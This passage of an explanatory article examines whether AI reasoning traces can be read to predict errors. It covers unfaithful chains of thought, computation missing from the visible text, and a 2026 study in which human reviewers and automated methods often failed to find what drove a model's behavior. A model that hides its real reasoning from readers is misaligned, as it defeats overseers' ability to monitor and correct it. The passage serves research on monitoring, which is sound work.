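| 80% | 16.4% to 24.6% | 25.5% to 50.3% |

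The second model recovered more often when it had room to reason and was given less of the faulty trace. Acting on an alarm early therefore gives an operator a better chance of correcting the answer, at least with this kind of repair. The questions that are still wrong after 80% of a trace may also be harder than those that are wrong after 20%, which would explain some of the difference.

A correlation between traces and errors isn't enough to explain a failure. A developer might find a false equation in a failed trace and add training examples that correct it, but the failures will continue if the equation had no influence on the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1's final answer isn't always the result of its reasoning chain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that written rationales are neither necessary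 nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. That conclusion is about explanation, and it doesn't settle whether the same text can be used to predict errors.

A trace is hardest to judge when it omits what caused the answer. In mathematics, a checker may still find a flaw in the derivation, but with a moral judgment or a choice between two defensible options, every sentence may look reasonable even if a hint determined the answer. Some computation may also not appear in the text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that irrelevant filler text improved many frontier models' accuracy on synthetic problems.

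*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, collects nine tasks in which the trace omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behavior. Human reviewers and language models with optimized prompts often did no better than chance. The researchers also tested probes, classifiers based on word frequencies, and an agent with tools for examining the model. The best method varied by task.

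The researchers based their comparison on data that differed from the training data, because good scores on familiar data often came from shortcuts specific to the dataset. On six of seven tasks, the method chosen for its score on familiar data beat the human reviewers on unfamiliar data. The results show that a capable reader with the full trace can miss the cause of a behavior, and that other signals sometimes reveal it. They don't show how often reading fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks on which it was likely to fail.
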